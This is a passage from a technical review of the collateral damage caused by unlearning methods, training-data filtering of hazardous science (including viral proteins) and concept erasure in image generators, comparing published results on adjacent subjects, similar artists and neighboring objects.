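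People have to decide where intended loss ends and unintended loss begins. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that no measurement on the model can establish this boundary, and that a drop on the adjacent set would be correct behavior if the set contained information the developer meant to remove. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is an established medicine, but it is made from botulinum toxin, a potential weapon, so reasonable people could disagree about whether unlearning should remove the answer.

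### Newer methods and larger models

Newer methods are designed to reduce the unintended damage. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU and similar methods for disturbing all of a model's internal features alike. It proposes disturbing them selectively, so that features shared by hazardous and harmless knowledge can survive. This addresses the right problem, and the experiment on forgetting real people gives some independent support for trying to reduce such damage. It showed that training more often on the retained examples closest to the forget set can save some related facts.

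But a newer method isn't necessarily a more precise one. In the tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the five methods that changed the model without wrecking it compare as follows:

| Method | Accuracy lost, forgotten | Accuracy lost, adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| SimNPO | 32.0% | 22.9% |
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% |

The methods that preserved more adjacent knowledge also forgot less, so a developer could make almost any method look harmless by applying it weakly. A fair comparison has to hold the amount of forgetting constant. For every method, the relative loss on adjacent questions was more than half the relative loss on the questions meant to be forgotten. Adaptive-RMU and SimNPO, each a later variant of another method in the table, had worse ratios than the originals.

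Nearly all of these results come from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the best systems of 2026. The few tests on larger models gave mixed results. RMU lowered Yi-34B's MT-Bench score by only 0.06 points, compared with 0.23 for Zephyr-7B, but the earlier version of the method lowered Yi-34B's MMLU score by 3.9 points, compared with 1.5 for Zephyr-7B. Hazardous and harmless knowledge may be more separate in larger models, which would make precise unlearning easier, but these figures don't show whether that is so.

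Even models of similar size can respond very differently. With the same settings, RMU lowered accuracy on the general part of MMLU by 1 point on Llama-3.1-8B and by 8.5 points on Zephyr-7B. The WMDP developers' own version of RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the whole test by about 1 point. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model that Ataee and Triantafillou tested, RMU left adjacent accuracy almost intact, but it didn't remove the hazardous knowledge either. The model answered 81.5 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning and 83 percent after. Most of the other methods had just as little effect on this model. The researchers had to run it at reduced numerical precision and did not search for stronger settings, so the result is weak evidence of how much hazardous knowledge a determined developer could remove from a large model, or how much other knowledge the model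 would lose.

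## Experiments on filtering hazardous science from training data

Filtering can make a model less useful to legitimate users in two ways. The filter may discard harmless documents by mistake, and the hazardous documents it correctly discards may also contain information that is useful for other tasks. For example, a paper on how a virus enters cells may also explain how cell membranes work.

Training two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered can show how much hazardous knowledge the filter removed and how much harmless knowledge was lost with it. A developer who trains only the filtered model can't tell whether it is weak in immunology because of the filter or because the corpus had little immunology to begin with.

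### Filtering whole documents

*Deep Ignorance*, published by EleutherAI in August 2025, describes a filter meant to remove the kind of knowledge that the WMDP biology questions cover. The researchers built a blocklist of about 6,000 terms by having a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. The rest go to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, including ordinary biology, so that it can tell a hazardous paper from a harmless one with similar vocabulary.

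However, the classifier was used only for the last 50 billion training tokens, which contained more instructional and specialist text. For the first 500 billion, both filtered models used the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42 percent of documents. In the last 50 billion, the blocklist alone removed 9.36 percent of documents and the blocklist with the classifier removed 4.96 percent, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged.

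This suggests many false positives, and so does *Beyond Data Filtering*, which cites a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 percent for the filter. In other words, the filter catches almost all the target documents, but more than half of what it flags is something else. If that precision held across the corpus, the filter would have discarded harmless documents making up about 4.7 percent of the total. The true share could be higher, because precision falls when target documents are rarer than in the test set. EleutherAI chose to remove too much rather than too little, and acknowledges that this may affect the model in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture.

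The researchers checked preserved quality with five tests. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, HellaSwag tests the ability to pick the most plausible continuation of a situation, and LAMBADA, also used in the toxicity experiments, tests the use of long-range context. The other two are parts of MMLU, one covering 53 subjects outside biology and the other covering high-school and college biology. They found "no apparent net degradation of non-bio capabilities".

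That conclusion covers subjects outside biology. The separate biology questions are a useful addition, and they represent students and teachers fairly well. They don't represent a hospital virologist or a genetic counselor, because the researchers left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of both parts. This was reasonable, since these subjects overlap with the WMDP questions and a drop in scores might be intended, but it means that a drop in either subject would count neither as successful removal nor as damage.

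Two other details of the study make the likely loss to biologists smaller. When the researchers used the classifier, they replaced the discarded documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. They also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on these when given the abstracts to read. A virologist who pastes in a paper can therefore probably still get help with it, though the model won't be able to mention a relevant finding from a paper that the virologist hasn't read.

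In its experiment on filtering weapons-related documents, Anthropic also used exam questions to check the model's chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues report that the filter cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by only a third. Other capabilities are easier to preserve when two thirds of the measured harmful knowledge remains, so this result doesn't show how much a more thorough filter would damage them.

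### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is crude because hazardous and harmless text often appear on the same page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models of this size have too little dangerous knowledge to measure.

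Their classifier judges each token from the text on both sides of it, so it can tell a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. In one version of the method, called loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens but does not learn to predict them. If $m_i$ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, the model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i (1 - m_i)\,\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

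The other version, called removal, also replaces the flagged tokens with a placeholder, which hides them from the model. This removes more medical knowledge but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

About 77 percent of the documents contained at least one medical token. A document-level classifier flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. If those documents were of average length, filtering them out would discard non-medical text amounting to about 9 percent of the corpus.

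To compare the two approaches, Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of each filter so that it removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million parameters at each setting. Among models with the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology. However, stricter token filters worsened performance in every subject.

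Token filtering also worked better in the largest models. With token removal, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the compute, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. Yet the two filtered models did equally well on MMLU's biology questions. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly compared with no filtering and had no effect on subjects further from medicine.

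The result depends on where the researchers drew the line between medicine and biology, which they based mostly on the topics of the medical exams they used as tests. They counted virology, immunology, neurology, medical genetics and human physiology as medicine, but not psychiatry, epidemiology, public health, pregnancy, childcare or non-medical biochemistry. For the biology test, they took papers from the preprint server bioRxiv, removed the medical ones, and then removed the medical tokens from the rest.

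This test represents plant biologists and biochemists reasonably well. It leaves out virologists and immunologists, whose fields the researchers meant to remove, and it leaves out the sentences in biology papers that are closest to medicine. We also learn little from it about psychiatrists, epidemiologists and midwives. The filter should have kept their subjects, which share a lot of vocabulary with medicine, but none of the tests of preserved quality scores those subjects separately.

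The researchers also trained chat versions of the largest models and graded their written answers to common health questions and general instructions, but not to biology questions. Asked about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, a model trained with document filtering described a rare condition in which the pancreas makes too little insulin. This loss of medical knowledge was intended, but if a filter did similar damage to an adjacent subject, a user could easily mistake the wrong answer for a competent one.

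### Effects on neighboring subjects

*Beyond Data Filtering* tested neighboring subjects separately. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. A weak filter dropped only articles that Wikipedia's classifier labels as biology. A strict filter also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on filtered data spent more of their training on the remaining subjects.

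Both filtered models predicted articles on culture, geography, history and society better than the unfiltered model did. But they predicted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment worse, especially the model trained with the strict filter. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have reported that filtering improved the model.

The weak filter removed no articles labeled as medicine or chemistry, but the model still did worse on those subjects because it had not read about biology. Some of the loss may come from removing articles that cover both biology and medicine, since each article received only one label.

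The experiment was mainly meant to test an alternative to filtering, in which biology is confined to a removable part of the model. The researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. Articles labeled as biology could change only these parameters. The researchers switched the reserved parameters off for some of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

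The resulting model did better on the neighboring subjects than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one, although it had lost more biology than either. It did slightly worse on general knowledge than the unfiltered model, by an amount equivalent to about 5 percent of the training compute.

The test articles represent people who look up medicine or chemistry in an encyclopedia, rather than clinicians or chemists at work. The researchers also note that prediction loss may not reflect performance on practical tasks. The size of the effect wouldn't carry over directly to a real safety filter, because removing all of biology is much more drastic than removing the parts related to weapons.

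In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used removable modules for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which are closer to the real concern, and for the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialized code. They express quality as a *compute ratio*, the share of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.5 means the ordinary model reaches that loss halfway through its training. At 800 million parameters, models trained on filtered data averaged 0.99 on a general mix of web pages, scientific papers and code, and the modular model did almost as well.

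That mix represents general users, and perhaps the average scientist. The main comparisons don't score immunology or ordinary microbiology separately, so the loss to people in fields close to virology could be anywhere from zero to substantial. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a hazardous subject may be impossible to separate cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Their method makes structured access easier, because a developer can leave the virology module on for approved users.

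### Protein models with and without viruses

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text, typically by filling in hidden ones. Biologists use these models to predict a protein's structure or how a mutation will affect it. Because the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus, some developers have left viral sequences out of the training data.

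The effect of filtering hazardous science from training data has been hard to measure. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. One group later trained it on some of the missing genomes and improved some of its abilities. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, because no unfiltered version exists. More is known about ESM3-open, a protein model whose developers reported a substantial loss in predicting mutations in viral proteins and little loss for other proteins.

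Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained their own twins, using the architecture of the popular model ESM-2 at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 percent of the training sequences. Wider filters removed proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote (0.26 percent) and from all viruses (0.88 percent). The widest filter also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, 4.77 percent in total.

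Filtering did almost no harm to performance on non-viral proteins. The loss changed by at most 0.008 at any model size, and an equivalence test ruled out a change of more than 0.02. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viruses barely changed the model's predictions in 186 laboratory datasets on mutations, and it improved predictions of which parts of a protein touch each other by 0.6 percentage points. These results are encouraging for people who design enzymes or antibodies, and the mutation datasets are closer to professional work than exam questions are.

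Filtering is most likely to harm performance on non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. These made up about 4 percent of the training sequences, and if they are equally common in the test data, averaging over all non-viral proteins would dilute any increase in their loss. In the models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the average loss on non-viral proteins by only 0.002. If the proteins that resemble viral ones accounted for all of that increase, their loss would have risen by about 0.05, which is still modest. But their loss could have risen more if the loss on other non-viral proteins fell.

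Results for viral proteins varied much more. The table shows how removing all viruses affected the 650-million-parameter model. "Listed pathogens" are human-infecting viruses that appear on official biosecurity control lists.

| Viral proteins | Test sequences | Rise in loss | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Other viruses that don't infect humans | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
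| Human-infecting, not listed | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Listed pathogens other than influenza A | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

The filter reduced performance most on human-infecting viruses that are *not* on the control lists. Perplexity rose by 43 percent for these viruses, compared with 7 percent for listed pathogens and less than 1 percent for influenza A. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77 percent of the increase in loss among well-represented families. The correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.34 for retroviruses but by only 0.02 for influenza's family. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that performance fell most on retroviruses partly because the unfiltered model performed best on them, which left the most room for decline.

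Maiwald and colleagues treat all viral proteins as the target, so by their standard this loss is a success. A laboratory working on an HIV vaccine would see it as collateral damage. The scores are the same in both cases, and the disagreement is only about which proteins belong in the reference distribution. The non-viral test set represents the work of most protein engineers, but it leaves out everyone who studies viruses for medical reasons.

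These researchers could repair much of the damage themselves if their laboratory has experience in machine learning. Further training on the missing viral proteins, most of which are public, restored average performance and cost less than 80 dollars in computing, though it slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins. A malicious user could do the same training, so the filter is a weak safeguard.

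The exact differences are somewhat uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once. Their statistical tests account for variation between proteins, but not for variation between training runs.

### The case for small, precise filters

Researchers who favor filtering can argue that most of this collateral damage comes from imprecise filters and will shrink as filters improve. EleutherAI calls better classification "a tractable engineering problem". Two results support this view. Filtering tokens, which is more precise than filtering documents, preserved more biology capability for the same loss of medical capability. And when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data of protein models, performance on the remaining families hardly changed, except perhaps in families with too few test sequences to judge.

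However, the Wikipedia experiment shows that correct labels don't eliminate the problem when subjects depend on each other. Removing little data also doesn't guarantee little harm. In the 650-million-parameter protein models, the narrowest filter raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.10. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences but raised the loss by only 0.16. A developer who reports that a filter removed a tenth of a percent of the corpus has shown that most users are unlikely to notice, but specialists in the missing subject may lose almost as much as they would with a far broader filter.

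The tests of whether filtering preserves a language model's quality use exam questions, text prediction and everyday instructions. They don't require the model to do a specialist's work, such as planning a vaccine study or interpreting an unusual laboratory result. One reason is that the models are too weak. EleutherAI stopped training its models once they answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and did not train them to follow instructions. If the unfiltered model can't plan a vaccine study either, comparing the two models on that task will show no loss from filtering.

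It's hard to predict how filtering would affect larger models. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subject widens as models grow. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more from specialist text. If so, a larger model might also lose more in adjacent subjects that depend on the missing documents. But Rathi and Radford argue that large models need fewer examples, so they can learn harmless knowledge from the text that remains. Their results support this for non-medical text in general, but nobody has tested it on the work of clinicians or virologists.

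The companies that train the largest models are in the best position to find out. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. But EleutherAI reviewed such announcements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had evaluated the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep their training methods secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

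## Experiments on erasing concepts from image generators

Researchers can see collateral damage to an image generator directly by comparing the images that the original and edited models produce from the same prompt. The prompts are usually captions of everyday scenes. Tests on subjects closer to the erased concept often show much more damage, though the amount depends on the method and on who picked the subjects.

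### How ESD removes a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, and later studies still use it for comparison. It edits Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. The aim is to make an image $x$ less likely the more clearly it shows the concept $c$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

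Here $P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)$ is the original model's probability that $c$ describes the image $x$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose this probability is 0.9 for one image and 0.1 for another. With $\eta = 1$, the edit makes the first image nine times rarer relative to the second. With $\eta = 3$, it makes it 729 times rarer.

A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities, but its noise predictions indicate how their logarithms change as the image changes. Taking logarithms and applying Bayes' rule therefore turns the aim into the noise-prediction target described earlier. Each of the 1,000 training steps starts from a picture of the concept that the edited copy has partly generated.

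The side effects depend on which parameters the developer allows to change. The words of the prompt influence the picture through the cross-attention layers. A version called ESD-x changes only these layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept, and the researchers recommend it for artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers, which help to draw every picture whatever the prompt. The researchers recommend it for nudity, because a generator can produce naked people even when the prompt doesn't mention nudity. Using ESD-u to erase Van Gogh also removed some of his features from other painters' styles.

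To measure the effect of erasure strength, they erased nudity with ESD-u at three settings and generated 1,000 images for each of ten object classes, such as golf balls, churches and French horns. They then used an image classifier to identify the object in each image.

| Strength $\eta$ | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

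Removing the last few points did a lot of collateral damage, as it did when language models unlearned harmful answers. These objects are also unrelated to nudity, so ESD-u's damage isn't limited to closely related concepts. The same is true when it erases an object. Across ten models, each with a different one of the ten classes erased, average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Erasing the French horn did the most harm, lowering accuracy on the other classes from 75.8 to 49.4 percent.

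### What COCO captions can measure

Gandikota and colleagues also tested the nudity edit on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. At the lowest strength, FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68, and the CLIP score fell slightly, from 0.1592 to 0.1585. By these two metrics, the edit slightly improved the generator, although an edit of the same strength made it worse at drawing objects.

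The researchers' explanation was that COCO is a curated dataset without nudity, so images from a generator that has stopped drawing naked people may resemble it more closely. The edit would then improve FID by doing what the developer wanted, which could hide a loss of quality elsewhere.

Li and colleagues argue that COCO scores mainly reflect general usability, because most COCO concepts are only weakly related to the erased ones. Their results from erasing "gun" illustrate this. They tested several methods, including their new method TICoE, which uses reference images as well as text, and measured how well each edited model preserved three kinds of object they considered similar to guns in shape or context. The last three columns give these scores in percent.

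| Method | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO | Phone | Camera | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | – | 98.0 | 92.5 | 96.3 |
| ESD | 0.302 | 31.76 | 79.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 |
| UCE | 0.312 | 35.56 | 93.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Co-Erasing | 0.304 | 35.94 | 53.1 | 39.7 | 55.6 |
| TICoE | 0.304 | 30.86 | 95.9 | 92.1 | 96.3 |

Neither CLIP score nor FID separates the methods that preserve other concepts from those that damage them. Co-Erasing and TICoE have the same CLIP score, but Co-Erasing lost more than half of its score on cameras and TICoE lost almost nothing. FID is nearly the same for UCE and Co-Erasing, although they score 87 and 40 percent on cameras. Most of the preservation scores are consistent with samples of about 50 to 65 images, so chance could explain differences of a few points but not a gap of 50.

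*Differential Vector Erasure* takes the opposite view, at least for unrelated content. Its method, DVE, corrects the image during generation without changing the model's parameters. The paper argues that the 480 COCO captions it uses for objects and styles are enough, because FID on a general dataset usually doesn't vary much with the concept erased, and because the methods rank in the same order on 480 captions as on 10,000.

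DVE has a better FID than a rival method, EraseAnything, on both the 480-caption and 10,000-caption sets for all three concepts checked, so the small set ranks the two methods the same way as the large one. But the small set is misleading when DVE is compared with the unedited model. After DVE erased Van Gogh, FID on 480 captions was 114.10, better than the original model's 115.27. On 10,000 captions it was 22.39, worse than the original's 21.32. The same reversal occurred with nudity and with churches. A developer can therefore use 480 captions to choose between two methods, but not to show that either one left quality intact.

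Someone who mostly wants pictures of buses and kitchens has good reason to care about COCO scores. However, the observation that FID hardly varies with the erased concept also supports the critics. Erasing guns and erasing Van Gogh should harm different neighboring concepts, and a developer can't identify them from a measure that gives much the same result in both cases.

### Losses on similar objects and artists

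Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, which tests an edited generator on concepts close to the erased one. It covers four kinds of relationship:

- Objects that look alike, such as cats and tigers
- Artists with similar styles, such as Edgar Degas and Mary Cassatt
- Members of the same broader category, such as goldfish and guppies
- Things that people often mention together, such as locks and keys

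A language model suggested many of the pairs, and the artists came from WikiArt, an online collection. The researchers then dropped concepts that existing generators drew badly.

They erased each main concept from Stable Diffusion, then generated ten images per prompt, with more than ten prompts per concept. They used CLIP to classify the images. The main measure of collateral damage, which the researchers call *sensitivity*, is the share of images of similar concepts that CLIP classifies correctly, so higher is better.

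They compared five methods. ESD is described above. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them step by step. MACE combines a similar calculation with small trained add-ons. Receler inserts small "eraser" layers, and AdvUnlearn builds on ESD's training. Receler and AdvUnlearn also train against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back. The table shows the percentage of images that CLIP recognized, averaged over 10 erased objects and 15 erased artists.

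| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

Every method degraded images in the styles of similar artists more than images of similar objects. After erasure with Receler, CLIP recognized only a third as many images in the style of similar artists as before.

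Some of this damage comes from erasing more thoroughly. UCE did the least damage to similar objects but also left the erased object recognizable in 42 percent of images. Even so, methods that erase about equally well can differ in how much they damage similar concepts. UCE and MACE removed artists almost equally well, yet UCE preserved 61 percent on similar artists and MACE 49 percent. ESD and AdvUnlearn were also close on removal, but ESD preserved 40 percent on similar artists and AdvUnlearn 27 percent.

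The results for cats show that tests on unrelated concepts can miss damage to related ones. After Receler erased "cat", recognition fell from 100 to 27 percent for tigers and from 94 to 12 percent for lynxes, but stayed at 100 percent for houses and hot-air balloons. AdvUnlearn kept tigers at 99 percent. AdvUnlearn uses COCO prompts as its default retain set, so testing it on COCO captions is close to testing it on its own training material.

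Recognition rates can miss damage too, since CLIP may still recognize a tiger with misplaced legs. Amara and colleagues asked 11 people at their institution to compare the original model's images of unerased concepts with those from the UCE version. UCE had the best sensitivity scores, but the participants preferred the original images for overall quality and saw fewer distortions in them.

The researchers also tried to protect neighboring concepts by adding them to the retain set. When they erased "cat", adding tigers and panthers improved pictures of similar animals, while adding houses, elephants and boats did not prevent distortions. Some distortions remained even with tigers and panthers, and cats gradually reappeared as the researchers added more of these similar animals. Adding adjacent questions to the retain set worked better in the language model experiment, where harmful answers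 did not return.

EraseBench deliberately includes difficult neighbors, so its averages overstate the loss to a typical user. But its artists are all famous historical painters, partly because the researchers left out concepts that generators draw badly. An illustrator with a small online presence would probably have been excluded, so the benchmark may understate the problem in this respect.

### People's judgments of style

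Gandikota and colleagues tested more recent styles in 2023 and got a more favorable result. They erased five modern artists and topics, including the painter Thomas Kinkade, the illustrator Kelly McKernan and a Japanese comic series. They then showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and a sixth image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth.

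After ESD-x erased an artist, participants' average rating for imitations of that artist fell from 3.21 to 1.12. To check for side effects, the researchers erased one artist and asked the model to imitate another. Participants were more likely to accept these images as genuine than images made with two other removal techniques, and the researchers concluded that ESD-x doesn't interfere with other styles.

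EraseBench suggests that this conclusion was too strong, since ESD lowered recognition of similar artists from 69 to 40 percent. The two studies may have edited different parameters, but they also made different comparisons, and ESD can do better than two other removal techniques while still doing worse than the original model. Gandikota and colleagues also acknowledge that ESD occasionally interferes with other styles.

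The ratings of real paintings help explain why similar artists are so vulnerable. Works by the same artist averaged only 3.85, and works by a similar human artist averaged 3.16. If people have trouble telling two artists apart, an erasure method will probably have trouble removing one and keeping the other.

### Erasing Van Gogh

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) reports how erasing Vincent van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 affected the model's images for four other artists. The measure is FID, apparently between images from the edited and original models, so 0 would mean no change. The table shows five of the seven methods compared in the paper. AdaVD and CARE, like DVE, work while the generator is producing an image.

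| Method | Monet | Picasso | Warhol | Caravaggio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 138.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| MACE | 69.8 | 65.8 | 83.4 | 75.4 |
| SPM | 32.3 | 62.3 | 58.3 | 61.5 |
| AdaVD | 2.7 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| CARE | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

Of these four artists, Monet is the closest to Van Gogh in period and manner. Concept Ablation changed Monet's style more than the other three artists' styles, but SPM, AdaVD and CARE changed it less. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because FID also depends on how varied each set of images is. Even so, art history seems to be a poor guide to which artists' styles a given method will damage. This fits the evidence from language models, where a list of subjects didn't reliably show which were close to a forget set.

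EraseBench pairs Van Gogh with Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard, who were also Post-Impressionists. It reports no separate scores for them, only the average over all 15 erased artists. On average, MACE lowers recognition of similar artists from 69.0 to 49.2 percent.

*Differential Vector Erasure* reports results on COCO captions for Flux, a newer generator. After ESD erased Van Gogh, the CLIP score on 480 captions fell from 30.85 to 30.77 on a 100-point scale, and FID rose from 115.27 to 115.89, both changes of less than 1 percent. A developer who saw only these two results would conclude that the edit had harmed nothing.

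The change of generator may explain part of the contrast with the results for artists. Flux barely imitated Van Gogh's style even before the erasure. A style classifier included him in its top five predictions for only 22 percent of the original model's images, so erasing his style may have required little change to the model. A clean comparison would test Cézanne, Caravaggio and COCO captions on the same edited model.

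### Methods designed to spare other concepts

Many newer methods promise to remove a concept without harming others, and they differ in what they protect. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, object to retain sets made of handwritten prompts. They argue that a few thousand prompts are "highly limited and potentially biased" compared with everything a generator can draw. Their method, SPM, instead samples points from the space in which the generator represents text, and trains the model to keep its original behavior at those points. The probability of drawing a point $c$ when erasing the target $c_{\text{tar}}$ is

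$$P(c) \propto \bigl(1 - |\cos(c, c_{\text{tar}})|\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

where the cosine measures similarity and $\alpha$ is a setting. With $\alpha = 1$, the method would draw a point with a similarity of 0.1 to the target 4.5 times as often as one with a similarity of 0.8. This gives synonyms of the target little protection, which is intended, but legitimate neighbors are close to the target too and get little protection for the same reason. In the figures that Upman and colleagues report for erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy with SPM, FID was 33.1 for Mickey Mouse and 34.7 for SpongeBob, compared with 18.3 for pictures of a legislator.

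CARE, the method that Upman and colleagues propose, tries to protect neighbors directly. In the cross-attention layers, each word of the prompt contributes a list of numbers called a value vector, which affects what the picture shows. The earlier method AdaVD removes the part of each value vector that points in the same direction as the target's vector $t$. But $t$ also contains features that the target shares with others, such as visible brushstrokes. CARE therefore records the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep, called anchors, as the rows of a matrix $B$, and removes a different direction:

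$$d = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{M} B^\top B + \gamma I\Bigr)^{-1} t$$

In a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate stand for brushwork that many painters share and the second for features unique to Van Gogh, with $t = (1, 1)$. If the only anchor is $(1, 0)$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, then $d$ is about $(0.83, 5)$, which points almost entirely toward the unique features. Suppose another painter's value vector is $(1, 0)$. Removing its full component along $t$ would leave $(0.5, -0.5)$, with half the brushwork gone, while removing its full component along $d$ would leave about $(0.97, -0.16)$. In practice, both methods adjust how much they remove according to how similar the vector is to the target.

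The setting $\gamma$ controls the balance between erasure and preservation. With a very large $\gamma$, CARE becomes identical to AdaVD. With a very small $\gamma$, it protects whatever lies in the span of the anchors, which can include the target. At $\gamma = 0.1$, images of the actor Bruce Lee matched his name almost as well as before erasure. Preservation scores were excellent at that setting, so they mean little unless the researcher also reports how much of the target was erased.

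At the settings the researchers chose, CARE usually preserved other concepts better than AdaVD. When Bruce Lee was erased, for example, FID for Tom Cruise was 5.9 with CARE and 13.1 with AdaVD. CARE did worse in some cases. For example, it changed Anne Hathaway slightly more than AdaVD did when erasing Melania Trump.

The detailed results for cartoon characters are less reassuring. After CARE erased Snoopy, FID for SpongeBob was low, at 7.4, but SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7, half as much as Snoopy's. The paper grays out the CLIP score because it uses only FID to judge preservation. The drop may be an anomaly, since SpongeBob's CLIP score stayed at 27.2 when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together. Even so, it shows that whether a neighbor appears unharmed can depend on the choice of score.

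### Who chooses the neighbors

Li and colleagues chose phones, cameras and umbrellas as neighbors of guns, and dolphins, whales and goldfish as neighbors of the tench, a freshwater fish. These are sensible choices, and testing them revealed damage that COCO scores had missed. However, the same researchers designed the erasure method, the preservation score and the list of neighbors. TICoE preserved all six neighbors almost perfectly, but it might have done worse on power drills, toy pistols or museum muskets.

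Upman and colleagues had less freedom in choosing tests, because they took their test concepts from the evaluation of AdaVD, along with the scores of the older methods. This makes it harder for them to favor their own method, although AdaVD's developers, who originally chose the concepts, also had a method to promote. The paper doesn't list CARE's anchors, so readers can't check how closely they resemble the test concepts. This matters because the projection form of the method guarantees protection only for value vectors in the span of the anchors. When the researchers tried anchors related to the target, both erasure and preservation got worse, so a developer can't simply add all of the target's neighbors to the list.

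One advantage of EraseBench is that its developers were not promoting their own erasure method. But the concepts a language model lists as neighbors may still differ from those that are neighbors in the generator, and the benchmark can miss damage in unexpected places.

*Differential Vector Erasure* found such damage when it erased 12 objects one at a time and tested the other 11 after each edit, with 20 images per object. The original model drew a recognizable banana every time, but only 13 of the 20 bananas were recognizable after the method erased the English springer, a breed of dog, 14 after it erased gas pumps, and 15 after it erased geese. Erasing the English springer did not harm Siamese cats, which most people would consider much closer to a dog, possibly because this version of the method steered pictures of the dog toward cats. With so many comparisons and so few images, some drops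 will be due to chance, but bananas did poorly after several unrelated edits, and few people would have put them on a list of neighbors to check.

### Nudity erasure and pictures of the body

Erasing nudity could affect people who need pictures of the human body for legitimate reasons, such as surgeons, midwives, medical illustrators and art teachers. The usual tests give little evidence of whether an edited generator can still draw what these people need, such as a mastectomy scar. For ESD, the published results are for everyday captions and ten kinds of object. For DVE, the main check of preserved quality after erasing nudity again uses COCO captions, on which the CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 30.04.

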